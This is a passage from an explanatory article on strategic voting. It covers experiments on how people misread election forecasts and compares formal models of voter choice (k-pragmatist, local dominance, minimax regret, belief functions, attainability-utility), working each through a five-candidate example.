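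| Westwood and colleagues | 55% of the vote | 87% | 60% |
| Westwood and colleagues | 87% chance of winning | 87% | 70% |

Some caution about a forecast is reasonable, since the total error of election polls is often twice the sampling error. Under a normal distribution, doubling the error would lower an 87% chance of winning to about 71%, which is close to the answers of people who had seen the 87% figure. Doubling the error would not justify an answer of 60% from people who had seen the vote share.

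Nor did respondents pay attention to the error when they had the information. Half of those who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points, and it made no difference to their answers. It should have made a large one, because a candidate at 55% with so small an error is almost certain to win. (The equivalent chance is only 87% because Westwood and colleagues calculated it from the spread of individual surveys, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The two-point margin applies to an average of 20 surveys. The formats were therefore not strictly equivalent, and people who took the margin of error at face value had even less reason to say 60%.)

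### Do probability forecasts keep people at home?

Westwood and colleagues argue that probability forecasts make the public too sure of the result, which lowers turnout and may have hurt Clinton in 2016. Respondents who saw an 87% chance of winning expected the candidate to get 65% of the vote, while those who saw a 55% vote share expected 56.5%. Across all the forecasts, respondents who saw a chance of winning were more certain who would win than those who saw a vote share, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

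Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment showed that people were underconfident. He is right about the judged chances, since people who had just read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at 70%. But the same people expected a landslide. A probability forecast can leave someone underconfident about who will win and badly wrong about the margin, and it is unclear which error matters more when they decide whether to vote.

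The evidence on turnout comes mainly from a game with 1,171 participants. In each of five rounds, they could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a forecast that gave both a vote share and a chance of winning. Participants voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Turnout fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points when one team had a 70% chance, and by 6.9 points when it had a 90% chance.

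The vote share had no detectable effect, but it may still have had one. The estimated effect per percentage point was 0.13 for shares and 0.17 for chances, but shares varied only between 40% and 60%, so the estimate for them was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Oleg Urminsky accepted that people misread forecasts but doubted that this changes elections. The misreading is small in close races, where a few missing voters could matter, and large in lopsided ones, where they probably could not. He and his colleagues also found that the forecast's format had no significant effect on people's intention to vote. Westwood and colleagues had a similar null result in their own survey. They attributed it to about 93% of respondents saying they would vote whatever they saw. Saying this takes no effort, and the game was meant to correct for that.

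Field experiments give more reason for doubt. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed voters real polls before the 2010 elections for governor in 13 US states. Some voters saw the closest recent poll in their state and others saw the most lopsided. The close polls made people think a very close result was more likely, but turnout did not change. The researchers repeated the test in 2014 with postcards to about 80,000 households and ruled out an effect on turnout larger than 0.8 percentage points. These polls gave vote shares, so the experiments do not directly test probability forecasts.

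### A forecast with more than two candidates

These experiments all involved two contenders. The first round of the 2022 French presidential election had several, and the top two would go through to a run-off. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,934 people in the days before that vote. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. Some respondents saw no forecast, and the rest saw one or more of three versions of a real forecast by *The Economist*: each candidate's projected vote share, the chance of reaching the run-off, and a verbal description of that chance.

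People tended to expect too large a vote share for each candidate they rated. Those who saw only the projected vote shares lowered their estimate for Emmanuel Macron by nearly five points, which made it more accurate. Those who saw only the chances of winning raised it by about as much, which made it less accurate than with no forecast. The two effects cancelled out among people who saw both.

Adding chances of winning to the forecast also made people's estimates of vote share less precise. Respondents gave the lowest and highest share they thought possible for each candidate, and the added chances widened this range for Macron, Marine Le Pen and Valérie Pécresse. This is evidence against the idea that probabilities simply make people more certain.

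The researchers then asked respondents to name the two candidates who would reach the run-off. Averaged over all the combinations, vote shares and chances improved these answers by the same amount. Neither alone made a significant difference, but the two together did. Barnfield and colleagues did not ask for a numerical chance, so their experiment does not show how people convert a vote share into one. But a voter who is thinking of compromising mainly needs to know which candidates are in contention, and the vote shares were as useful for that as the calculated chances.

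### Why judged chances are too flat

In the American studies, people who saw a vote share put the leader's chance of winning much too close to 50%. An error about coin tosses may explain part of this.

After the 2010 elections, Gerber and colleagues asked the voters in their study to imagine 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and divide 100% among seven ranges for the number of heads. The range from 481 to 519 should get 78%. On average, the voters gave it 44%, putting far too much probability on lopsided results. Economists call this error non-belief in the law of large numbers, which states that the proportion of heads approaches one half as the number of tosses grows.

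By the normal approximation, an answer of 44% implies a standard deviation of about 33 heads in 1,000 tosses, roughly 2.1 times the true figure of about 16. People answered as if 1,000 tosses were no more reliable than about 220.

A voter who exaggerates the spread of election results in the same way will underestimate the leader's chance of winning. If Urminsky and colleagues' participants had multiplied the error in the forecast by 2.1, they would have turned the 74% chance into 62%; their actual answer was 59%. For Westwood and colleagues' 55% vote share, the same adjustment turns 87% into 70%, and the actual answer was 60%. The coin-toss error could therefore account for most of the first gap and nearly two-thirds of the second. Some of the remainder could come from people who gave the vote share itself as the chance of winning, as many of Westwood and colleagues' respondents apparently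 did. But different people judged the coin tosses and the forecasts, so the match is only suggestive.

The next table applies the same exaggeration to the three leading candidates in the running example.

| Candidate | Poll share | Winning chance | Chance with 2.1 times the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| q4 | 34% | 92% | 70% |
| q5 | 27% | 7% | 21% |
| q2 | 24% | 1% | 9% |

The flattened chances are still steeper than the poll shares, but they make the race look much more open than it is. They also change the best vote under the calculus of voting from q4 to q2, as a doubled spread does.

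Even with the exaggerated spread, q1, who is 75 votes behind, would have only about a 0.03% chance of winning. If supporters think a candidate like this can win, they must be making some other mistake. Gerber and colleagues found signs of one when they asked voters how likely the election for governor was to be extremely close. The median answer was 10% for a margin of less than 100 votes and 20% for less than 1,000. Of 835 contested elections for governor since 1950, one had a margin below 100 votes and nine had a margin below 1,000. Even voters with a master's degree or a doctorate gave median answers of 5% and 10%.

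Voters who made a larger error about the coin also gave higher probabilities of a very close election, even after the researchers controlled for education and income. But an exaggerated spread cannot by itself explain an answer of 10%. New Hampshire, the smallest state in the study, had about 450,000 voters. If every possible division of their votes were equally likely, the chance of a margin below 100 votes would be about 1 in 4,500.

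People must also be inflating very small probabilities directly. Gerber and colleagues cite research on insurance in which people chose as if almost impossible events had a 6% to 8% chance. Similar inflation would give q1's supporters a reason to stay loyal, even though the true chance is less than one in a billion.

Voters with a larger coin-toss error also predicted a wider margin of victory, so they did not think of elections as close in general. They seem to have given too much probability to unlikely results of any kind. But someone who spreads their answers fairly evenly over the options a survey offers would show the same pattern without having any particular belief about coins or elections.

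### Wishful thinking

People may also overestimate a candidate's chance because they want that candidate to win. When a voter's favourite is behind, this wishful thinking is hard to tell apart from a flattened judgment, since both raise the judged chance. When the favourite is ahead, wishful thinking still raises the judged chance, but flattening lowers it.

In Westwood and colleagues' main survey, the candidate in the forecast was always the one respondents had reason to prefer. When that candidate had an 87% chance of winning, respondents still put the chance at 70% or 60%, depending on the format. Any wishful thinking was too weak to offset their tendency to judge the chance as closer to 50% than the forecast did.

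In a small follow-up with 178 people, Westwood and colleagues varied which candidate was ahead. When the rival to the respondent's preferred candidate led, respondents put the probability of victory about 15 points lower and the expected vote share about 13 points lower. The researchers present this as evidence of motivated reasoning, but their brief account does not make clear whose victory respondents were judging. If respondents were judging the leader's chances, a gap of 15 points is a large bias. If they were judging their preferred candidate's chances, they may just have been following the forecast, which gave a chance of either 41% or 58%.

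## Rules that only ask who is still in the race

A voter can vote strategically without estimating each candidate's probability of winning. They only need to sort the candidates into those who might win and those who won't, then vote for the one they prefer among those who might. Under this rule, seeing the candidates' chances as much closer together than they are does no harm unless it puts a candidate in the wrong group.

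### The first k candidates in the poll

Under the k-pragmatist rule, the voter votes for their favourite among the k candidates with the highest poll scores. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, formalized the rule for voters who cannot work out the best response to a poll or don't think it worth the effort. Reijngoud (2011), in a thesis with the same title, describes an earlier version of the idea, a 1983 model by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn in which people vote for their favourite among a few front-runners in the latest poll.

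In the running example, the order in the poll is q4, q5, q2, q1, q3.

| k | Candidates considered | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q4 | q4 |
| 2 | q4, q5 | q4 |
| 3 | q4, q5, q2 | q2 |
| 4 | q4, q5, q2, q1 | q1 |

A voter with k = 5 always votes truthfully. With k = 4, the voter still votes for q1, even though its chance of winning is less than one in a billion. q1 is in fourth place, which is enough under this rule whether it trails the leader by five votes or 75.

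If everyone has the same k, at most k candidates can receive votes. *Multi-agent simulation of voter's behaviour* (2021) notes this limitation of its three-pragmatist rule, although that rule gave the study's most accurate results. Fairstein and colleagues avoid the problem by letting k vary between voters.

Suppose that people see one poll after another and all apply the rule with the same k. They vote truthfully in the first poll and may change their votes later, one person at a time. Votes then move only from candidates outside the leading k to candidates inside it, so the leading group stays the same. Reijngoud and Endriss prove that each voter changes at most once.

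The first poll therefore determines who is in contention. This can exclude a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each of the others one-on-one. If everyone uses k = 2, a Condorcet winner in the top two of the first poll is certain to win, and one in third place is certain to lose. In Reijngoud and Endriss's simulations with 50 voters and five candidates, polls still made plurality more likely to elect the Condorcet winner, and k = 2 helped more than k = 3. With more than 12 candidates, k = 3 helped more, probably because the Condorcet winner was then less likely to start in the top two.

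### Candidates within reach of the leader

A voter can count candidates as still in the race if they are within a certain distance of the leader in the poll, rather than above a fixed rank. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) uses this idea in a model where the voter treats every result close to the poll as possible, without considering which are likelier, and avoids any vote that another vote dominates. One vote dominates another if it is never worse for the voter, and sometimes better, across these possible results.

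The voter's uncertainty, r, determines how near a result has to be. In the version that Fairstein and colleagues use, each candidate's final score may be up to rn votes above or below the poll, where n is the number of voters. The leader could lose rn votes while a rival gains rn, so a rival can catch up from as far as 2rn behind. The possible winners are therefore all the candidates whose score is at least the leader's score minus 2rn. (Meir and colleagues mostly limit the total number of votes added or removed instead. They also allow for one extra vote, because the voter's own ballot could close the last gap.)

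The voter next rules out the least preferred of the possible winners. A vote for that candidate can change the result only by taking a win, or a share of one, from a possible winner the voter prefers, so it can never help the voter and could do harm. The voter then chooses their favorite of the remaining possible winners.

In the example, with r = 0.01, each score may move by about three votes. The cutoff is 100 − 5.9 = 94.1, so q4 is the only possible winner and the voter votes for q1. With r = 0.08, each score may move by 23.6 votes and the cutoff drops to 52.8. Now q4, q5 and q2 could all win. The voter rules out q5 and votes for q2.

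At r = 0.01, the voter votes truthfully for q1 despite being sure that q1 will lose, because they are equally sure that q4 will win whatever they do. No vote changes the winner in any result they consider possible, so no vote dominates another, and the voter chooses their favourite of all five candidates, q1. In the original version, Meir and colleagues have such a voter keep their current vote, even if it is for their least preferred candidate, but they suggest adding a tiny bonus for honesty, which would bring the voter back to q1.

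Local dominance differs most from the calculus of voting in this case. A voter who maximizes expected utility and trusts the poll just as much would choose q4, because a tie between q4 and q5 is still much more likely than any other tie. The local-dominance voter treats all these unlikely ties as impossible, so their relative chances don't affect the vote.

Working through every value of r gives four ranges.

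| r | Votes by which each score may move | Possible winners | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.034 | Fewer than 10 | q4 | q1 |
| 0.034 to 0.051 | 10 to 15 | q4, q5 | q4 |
| 0.051 to 0.127 | 15 to 37 | q4, q5, q2 | q2 |
| Above 0.127 | More than 37 | q4, q5, q2, q1, and eventually q3 | q1 |

The voter is truthful when r is low, because nothing can change the result, and also when r is high, because even q1 might win. In simulated electorates, Meir and colleagues found that strategic voting likewise rose and then fell as they raised r from 0 to 15 votes, in all 108 preference distributions they tried.

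Choosing a sensible r is hard. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of 295 is about 5.7 points. A voter who used that as r would vote for q2, although the exact calculation favours q4. The cutoff allows for q4 being at the bottom of its range while q2 is at the top of its own, but both errors together are much less likely than either alone. With the same shares and ten times as many votes, the margin shrinks to 1.8 points, so only q4 is a possible winner and the voter goes back to voting for q1.

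A voter who keeps r fixed ignores the size of the electorate, because rn grows in proportion to n. In *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty*, Meir (2014) defends a similar assumption as a description of how people think, citing the neglect of sample size in Tversky and Kahneman's hospital problem. In Meir's version, each score can rise or fall by a factor of 1 + r, and the cutoff is the leader's score divided by (1 + r)². Measuring distance by ratio also makes a large difference to weak candidates. In the example, q2 becomes a possible winner at r = 0.20, but q1 does so only at r = 1, when scores may double or halve.

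Local dominance also predicts that repeated polls lead to an equilibrium, where nobody wants to change their vote. Meir and colleagues prove this for voters who have the same r, start from truthful votes and move one at a time. With n voters and m candidates, reaching equilibrium takes at most n(m − 1) vote changes. Voters leave candidates below the cutoff for candidates above it, so the winner's score never falls and the set of possible winners can only shrink.

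Meir removes most of these conditions. In a model where each voter's influence is negligible, voters still reach an equilibrium even if they have different values of r, start from any set of votes and change their votes in groups. Mixing values of r also gives more realistic results. In simulations by Meir and colleagues, the top two candidates took about the same share of the vote as before, but far fewer elections left all the other candidates with no votes.

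### Minimax regret

Local dominance uses no probabilities, but it uses the poll to decide what is possible. An earlier proposal, in Ferejohn and Fiorina's *The Paradox of Not Voting* (1974), used neither. It applied minimax regret, a criterion that the comment *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?* attributes to L. J. Savage. Regret is the best payoff a person could have had if they had known the true situation in advance, minus the payoff they got. The person picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

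Ferejohn and Fiorina wanted to resolve the paradox of voting. With two candidates, a person who stays home might miss the chance to make or break a tie. Their regret would then be half the utility gap between the candidates, minus the cost of voting. A person who votes can regret at most the cost of voting. Voting therefore has the smaller maximum regret whenever it costs less than a quarter of the gap, however unlikely a tie is.

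To choose a candidate, the voter in the running example has to consider every conceivable tie. In the table, which covers ties between two candidates, an unbroken tie is worth the average of their utilities.

| Vote | Tie that causes the most regret | Best payoff | Payoff from this vote | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 and q5 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| q2 | q1 and q5 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| q3 | q1 and q5 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
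| q4 | q1 and q4 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| q5 | q1 and q5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The truthful vote, q1, has the smallest worst regret, even though three-way ties raise some of the figures. A voter's greatest regret comes from letting the worst candidate keep the favourite from winning, and only a vote for the favourite rules that out. Ferejohn and Fiorina show that a voter who minimizes their worst regret never votes for their second choice in a three-candidate election.

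That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fact that people do compromise. The economist Gordon Tullock took it further in a reply. Most US states let voters write in a name, so an election has as many potential candidates as there are people. By this rule, anyone who would like to be president should write in their own name, because they would regret missing that chance most. This happens because the rule gives a tie involving a write-in candidate as much weight as a tie between the two front-runners.

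Meir fixes the criterion by counting only regrets that could arise in election results close to the poll. At r = 0.08, the voter in the example no longer worries about q1, and the worst regrets change.

- q2: 5, if q4 and q5 tie
- q4: 20, if q2 and q4 tie
- q5: 30, if q2 and q5 tie

A vote for q1 or q3 could bring a regret of at least 15, because it would leave a tie between q2 and q5 unbroken. The best vote is q2, the same as under local dominance. Meir proves that whenever there are at least two possible winners, the vote with the smallest worst-case regret is for the voter's favourite among them.

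Regret gives the voter a reason to prefer q2 to q4, which local dominance does not. At r = 0.08, a vote for q2 does not dominate a vote for q4, because q4 and q5 might tie with q2 behind them, and then a vote for q4 would be better. Dominance alone leaves the voter free to choose either, so the preference for q2 has to be added as an assumption.

The two approaches can still differ over repeated polls. A local-dominance voter who already supports q4 has no reason to switch, but a regret-minimizing voter switches to q2. Meir finds that some electorates with mixed values of r have no equilibrium, because regret gives voters more reasons to switch. When there is only one possible winner, every regret is zero, so the criterion doesn't favor any candidate. The experiments on regret that Meir cites are about whether people vote, so they don't test how regret affects which candidate they choose.

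### Between a set and a probability

A voter who considers a set of possible results takes a result just inside the boundary as seriously as the poll itself. A full probability distribution avoids this, but requires a probability for every result. Surugue and Destercke combine the two with belief functions. A belief function divides a total weight of 1 among sets of results, without specifying how each set's weight is divided among the results in it. It represents the belief of a local-dominance voter if all the weight is on one set, and is an ordinary probability distribution if every set with weight contains a single result.

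Their smallest complete example has three voters and three candidates, a, b and c, with ties going to whoever comes first in the alphabet. The second voter intends to vote for b, and the third is certain to vote for c. The first leans towards a but might vote for b, so the belief function puts a weight of 0.5 on a vote for a and 0.5 on a vote for either a or b.

The second voter prefers b to c and c to a, and is considering a switch to c.

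- If the first voter chooses a, all three candidates tie and a wins. Switching would elect c instead, a gain that counts as +1.
- If the first voter chooses b, then b wins anyway. Switching would elect c instead, a loss that counts as −1.

The definite half of the weight contributes 0.5. The other half contributes between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on how it is divided, so the expected gain from switching is between 0 and 1.

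A local-dominance voter would stay with b, because switching does harm in one of the two possible results. Surugue and Destercke's voter can use the Hurwicz criterion, which multiplies the worst expectation by α and the best by 1 − α, then adds them. With α = 1/3, switching has a value of 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so the voter switches. If only 0.2 of the weight were on a definite vote for a, the expectation would range from −0.6 to 1, and a voter with α above 0.625 would stay with b.

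The same method can describe a poll that is a less trustworthy guide to results further from it. In another example with 30 voters, a weight of 0.5 is on the set of results nearest the poll, 0.3 is on a wider set that includes them, and 0.2 is on an even wider set.

Surugue and Destercke extend both convergence results for local dominance to beliefs like these, where the weights decrease with distance from the poll. Their first theorem builds on Meir and colleagues' result and covers voters who switch only if the worst expectation is not negative and the best is positive. Their second builds on Meir's more general result and covers voters who use the Hurwicz criterion with α above one half.

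Under the first extension, a voter behaves exactly like a local-dominance voter whose r is the widest radius, whatever the weights. Each of the nested sets includes some result in which switching makes no difference, so the worst case for a set is never above zero. The worst expectation is therefore negative unless switching does no harm anywhere in the widest set. Under the Hurwicz criterion the weights do matter, since a likely gain near the poll can outweigh possible harm further away.

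Convergence can fail if voters are less cautious. Surugue and Destercke give an example with ten voters and four candidates, in which voters treat every result within one vote of the current scores as equally likely and switch whenever doing so would improve more of those results than it would worsen. Two of the voters then switch back and forth forever. Surugue and Destercke attribute this to the voters' optimism rather than to the use of probabilities, because a coarser probability model with a cautious rule does converge. They have not yet fitted the model to real votes, and they warn that it could need very many parameters.

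### Ranks, gaps and sharp cutoffs

The k-pragmatist rule needs only the order of the candidates, which a voter can remember from a headline. Local dominance also requires the gaps between them. The difference matters most when one candidate is far ahead. Suppose the poll gave q4 280 of the 295 votes, q5 six, q2 five, q1 four and q3 none. A voter with k = 3 would desert q1 for q2, as in the original example, although q2 is only one vote ahead of q1 and neither has any hope. A local-dominance voter with r = 0.08 would see that the race is over and vote for q1. (Fairstein and colleagues also test a leader-biased version, in which this voter backs q4.)

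Under both rules, a small shift in support can change the vote when a candidate is near the cutoff. With k = 4, if three of q1's supporters moved to q3, q1 would drop to fifth place and the voter would switch to q2, even though the shift doesn't affect who can win. With r = 0.05, the local-dominance cutoff is 70.5 and q2 has 70 votes, so the voter chooses q4. If one supporter of q5 moved to q2, the voter would choose q2 instead.

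Any rule that returns a single vote has to switch from one candidate to another at some point. The calculus of voting switches where the two votes have the same expected value, so a slight misreading of the poll does little harm. A cutoff rule can switch where one vote is clearly better than the other. At r = 0.05, one voter's change of mind moves the choice from q4 to q2, even though the exact calculation still gives a vote for q4 about twice the value of a vote for q2.

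Neither rule depends on how much the voter prefers one possible winner to another. With k = 3 or r = 0.08, the voter in the example picks q2 over q4, although q4 is 30 votes ahead. They would make the same choice if q2 were worth 11 to them instead of 30, with q4 still worth 10.

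## Weighing poll standing against preference

Fairstein and colleagues propose the attainability-utility (AU) rule, which, unlike the cutoff rules, depends on how much more the voter likes one candidate than another. The voter gives each candidate an attainability, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the candidate's poll share, then combines this number with the candidate's utility and votes for the candidate with the highest score. A voter can therefore choose a candidate with a weak poll result if they like that candidate enough.

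### A rule for simulated referendums

The idea comes from work on referendums in which people vote on several yes-or-no proposals at once. Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*, studied what happens when a voter's preference on one proposal depends on whether another passes. Someone might want a new tram line only if a tax to pay for it also passes, but they can't state that condition on a ballot that asks about each proposal separately.

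Voters who all vote for their favourite outcomes can produce a result that nobody wants. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (Kavner, Meir and colleagues, 2023) describes an example with three voters and three proposals. Each voter's favourite outcome is a different pair of proposals passing, and all three voters like it least when every proposal passes. If they vote for their favourite outcomes, each proposal gets two votes out of three, so every proposal passes.

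Bowman and colleagues suggested holding the vote repeatedly and letting people revise their votes after each result. They tested this in a computer simulation, so they needed a rule for how the simulated voters would react. As Fairstein and colleagues restate it, the attainability of proposal j depends on s, the share of voters expected to support it:

A(j) = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(β(s − 1/2))

A proposal's attainability, A(j), is 0.5 when it has exactly half the vote. It rises towards 1 as the share increases and falls towards 0 as the share decreases, and the number β (beta) controls how quickly it changes. To find the attainability of a whole outcome, the voter multiplies together A(j) for every proposal that passes and 1 − A(j) for every proposal that fails. They then multiply this by the outcome's utility and vote for the outcome with the highest product. According to Fairstein and colleagues,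 the original simulations also multiplied in other factors, such as learning from past rounds.

Suppose a voter values having both the tram and the tax at 10, having neither at 6, having only the tram at 2, and having only the tax at 0. In the last round, 60% supported the tram and 20% supported the tax. With β = 5, the attainabilities are 0.65 for the tram and 0.19 for the tax.

- Both pass: 0.65 × 0.19 × 10 = 1.2
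- Neither passes: 0.35 × 0.81 × 6 = 1.7
- Only the tram passes: 0.65 × 0.81 × 2 = 1.1
- Only the tax passes: 0

The voter most wants both to pass, but now votes against both. If the tax had won 45% support, they would have voted for both.

The attainabilities of the four outcomes add up to 1, as probabilities should, but Bowman and colleagues' rule does not maximize expected utility. Suppose the attainabilities are the true chances and the two results are independent. The vote on the tax matters only if the tax is tied. The voter then gains 8 from passing it if the tram passes and loses 6 if the tram fails. The tram will probably pass, so the voter should support the tax. If the tram is tied, the voter gains 10 from passing it if the tax passes and loses 4 if the tax fails. The tax will probably fail, so the voter should oppose the tram. The best ballot is yes to the tax and no to the tram,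 which is the outcome this voter likes least. The rule gives that ballot a score of zero because the voter picks a whole outcome to aim for, although one ballot will hardly ever decide more than one of the results.

This matters less in a simulation that tests whether repeated voting helps. In *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, Grandi, Lang and colleagues report that repeated voting significantly improved voters' average utility in simulation. They also found an improvement with human voters, who voted on two issues in groups of three, five or seven until the same outcome had come up three times or they had voted 12 times. But Kavner and colleagues show that voters who respond exactly to the latest result can cycle without settling. In their simulations, local-dominance voters with some uncertainty almost always reached an equilibrium, but more uncertainty reduced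 the gain in welfare.

In an experiment by Grandi and colleagues, some participants had to vote before seeing any results, choosing between an option that could lead to their best or worst outcome and one that could lead only to something in between. Depending on the election, between 63% and 82% chose the first option. The two options have the same expected value if the payoffs are evenly spaced and the other issue is equally likely to go either way. Under Bowman and colleagues' rule, a voter who knows nothing treats every outcome as equally attainable and votes for their favourite, as most participants did. But a voter who simply votes truthfully would do the same, and the experiment did not test the rule itself.

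### From proposals to candidates

To adapt the rule to plurality elections with m candidates, Fairstein and colleagues replace one half with 1/m, the average share:

A(c) = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(β(s(c) − 1/m))

Here s(c) is candidate c's share of the poll. The 2018 version of the work uses a logistic curve instead, A(c) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(s(c) − 1/m))). Both curves are S-shaped and give a candidate with an average share 0.5, but the logistic curve gets close to 0 and 1 much sooner.

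A proposal needs half the vote to pass, but the average share is not a threshold for winning, and a candidate can be well above it and have no chance. With three or more candidates, the attainabilities also generally no longer add up to 1.

Bowman and colleagues' voters all give attainability and utility equal weight. Fairstein and colleagues let each voter strike a different balance with a second number, α (alpha), between 0 and 2. The voter chooses the candidate with the highest value of

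(ε + u(c))^α × A(c)^(2 − α)

With α = 1, the formula is essentially attainability times utility. A voter with α = 2 ignores the poll and votes truthfully, and one with α = 0 always votes for the poll leader. The small constant ε deals with candidates whose utility is zero.

The balance depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. Choosing with α = 1.5 is equivalent to multiplying attainability by the cube of utility, and choosing with α = 0.2 is equivalent to multiplying it by the ninth root. Mathematically, α acts like an attitude to risk. A voter with a high α exaggerates differences in utility and gambles on the candidate they prefer, while a voter with a low α sees little difference and takes the safer candidate.

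### The rule in the running example

The five candidates have an average share of 20%. Candidate q2 has 23.7%, which is 0.037 above average, and multiplying by β = 5 gives 0.186. The arctan of that is 0.184, and dividing by π gives 0.059. Adding 0.5 gives q2 an attainability of 0.56. The table shows all five candidates, with ε too small to matter.

| Candidate | Utility | Winning chance | Attainability | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 1.5 |
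|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 40 | almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 13.3 | 146 |
| q2 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 16.8 | 123 |
| q3 | 20 | almost 0 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 6.3 | 50 |
| q4 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 6.9 | 26 |
| q5 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote goes to q4 when α is 0.2, to q2 when it is 1 and to q1 when it is 1.5. It switches from q4 to q2 when α is about 0.33, and from q2 to q1 when α is about 1.28.

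At α = 1, the voter chooses q2 only if it is worth at least about 24. If q2 were worth only 11, this voter would switch back to q1, while the vote of a k-pragmatist voter with k = 3 would not change.

The attainabilities differ greatly from the winning chances. They add up to 2.5, not 1. The leader, q4, is about 90 times as likely to win as q2 but only 1.24 times as attainable. q4 has 1.43 times as many votes as q2, so the gap in attainability is smaller than the gap in the poll. With five candidates and β = 5, a candidate with no votes has an attainability of 0.25, and one with every vote has 0.92.

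The curve looks more reasonable as a description of how people judge chances. With two candidates, 1/m is one half, so the formula can be compared with the American studies in which people saw a vote share and judged the chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues' respondents judged that a 55% share meant a 60% chance, which the formula gives when β is about 6.5. Urminsky and colleagues' participants judged that 52.7% meant a 59% chance, which takes a β of about 11. To match the chances in the forecasts, 87% and 74%, β would have to be about 46 and 35. The comparison doesn't confirm the formula, because a curve with one adjustable number can fit any single answer of this kind, but it does suggest that a low β fairly describes the flattened chances people have in mind.

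### What β and α stand for

Fairstein and colleagues suggest thinking of β as how accurate the voter believes the poll to be, like r in local dominance and η in the calculus of voting. This interpretation fits when β is low. At β = 0, every candidate has an attainability of 0.5, so the voter ignores the poll and votes truthfully.

It works badly when β is high, because complete trust in a poll should make only the leader look certain to win. Instead, as β grows, attainability approaches 1 for every candidate with an above-average share and 0 for every candidate below the average. In the example, q4, q5 and q2 are all above the 20% average, so a voter with a very high β treats all three as certain winners and picks q2, unless α is exactly 0 or 2.

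Under complete trust in the poll, the calculus of voting with a large η gives a vote for q4, local dominance with a tiny r gives a vote for q1, and the AU rule with a huge β gives a vote for q2. At α = 1, the AU rule cannot produce a vote for q4 at any value of β, because q2's attainability never falls below 0.5. This keeps q2's score at 15 or more, while q4's score cannot exceed 10.

The choice between the two curves also matters. The 2018 version gives the votes for four settings with the logistic curve, and the last column below adds the votes with the arctan curve.

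| α | β | Vote, logistic curve | Vote, arctan curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 30 | q2 | q1 |
| 1.8 | 10 | q1 | q1 |
| 0.2 | 30 | q4 | q4 |
| 0.2 | 10 | q4 | q4 |

In the first row, the logistic curve gives q1 an attainability of 0.03 and the arctan curve gives 0.09. This difference is enough to change the vote, so the same β has different effects in the two versions.

It is also hard to infer how a voter behaves from the fitted parameters, because different values can describe the same voter. Someone who always votes truthfully fits α = 2 with any β, or β = 0 with any α above zero. Fairstein and colleagues fitted the rule to individual participants and found that the values of β clustered around 15 and 30, but they attributed the clusters to how they chose among parameter values that fitted equally well.

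The fitted α was much higher in elections with fewer than ten voters. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that voters give utility more weight when they have a substantial chance of being decisive. If so, people respond to something like the chance of casting the decisive vote. The formula doesn't include the number of voters, so this response can only appear as a change in α.

### Scoring candidates one at a time

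A voter who follows the rule never casts a dominated vote, because the dominating candidate has higher utility and higher attainability, and therefore a higher product, for any α and β between the extremes.

In a race with ten candidates, the calculus of voting requires a voter to consider 45 pairs, while the AU rule requires ten separate judgments. Fairstein and colleagues base much of their case for the AU rule's plausibility on this difference. They point out that local dominance was also meant to spare voters the probabilities, but it still requires voters to think about ties. Fairstein and colleagues suspect that even this is too demanding. Of the models they compare, only the k-pragmatist rule is easier to apply, and they think it may be too simple. They expect the AU rule's advantage to grow in elections with more candidates.

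Voters don't compute an arctan, so the rule can only describe them if they behave as if they did. They would need to have a rough sense of how well each candidate is doing and how much they like each one, and to let one make up for the other. That is believable, but it requires a good deal more of a voter than the k-pragmatist rule does.

The drawback of judging candidates separately is that a candidate's attainability does not depend on how the others are doing. In a five-candidate race with β = 5, a candidate on 34% has an attainability of 0.69 whether they lead the poll, as q4 does, or trail a rival on 63% and have almost no chance of winning.

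The number of candidates affects attainability even when it shouldn't. Suppose a sixth candidate joins the example and gets no votes in the poll. Nobody's chance of winning changes, but the average share drops from 20% to 16.7%. Every candidate therefore looks better by comparison, and q1's attainability rises from 0.33 to 0.38. At α = 1 the voter still chooses q2. With fifteen such candidates, the voter would narrowly choose q1, a favourite who is almost certain to lose, because attainability rises proportionally more for weak candidates like q1.

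### The missing zero point

A more basic objection is that the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary in expected-utility theory, like the zero on a thermometer. Adding the same amount to every candidate's utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it should not change any decision. It has no effect on the calculus of voting, which uses only those differences.

It does affect the AU rule. If every utility in the example goes up by 100, the scores at α = 1 become:

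- q1: 140 × 0.33 = 47
- q2: 130 × 0.56 = 73
- q4: 110 × 0.69 = 76

The vote moves from q2 to q4, although the voter's preferences are just as strong as before. Adding any constant greater than about 73 has this effect. A larger constant makes the candidates seem more alike in proportion, so the vote depends more on the poll.

The problem is easy to overlook in the experiments, because the payoffs were usually sums of money and the worst candidate paid nothing. A government election has no such natural zero. A voter who says that one party is twice as good as another has already chosen a zero point, perhaps without noticing. In the formula, ε has the same effect as the added constant, and Fairstein and colleagues mention that it can control the range of utilities. Used this way, ε is a third number to fit for each voter, and it proved useful when some payoffs were negative.

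### Who should multiply utility by the chance of winning?

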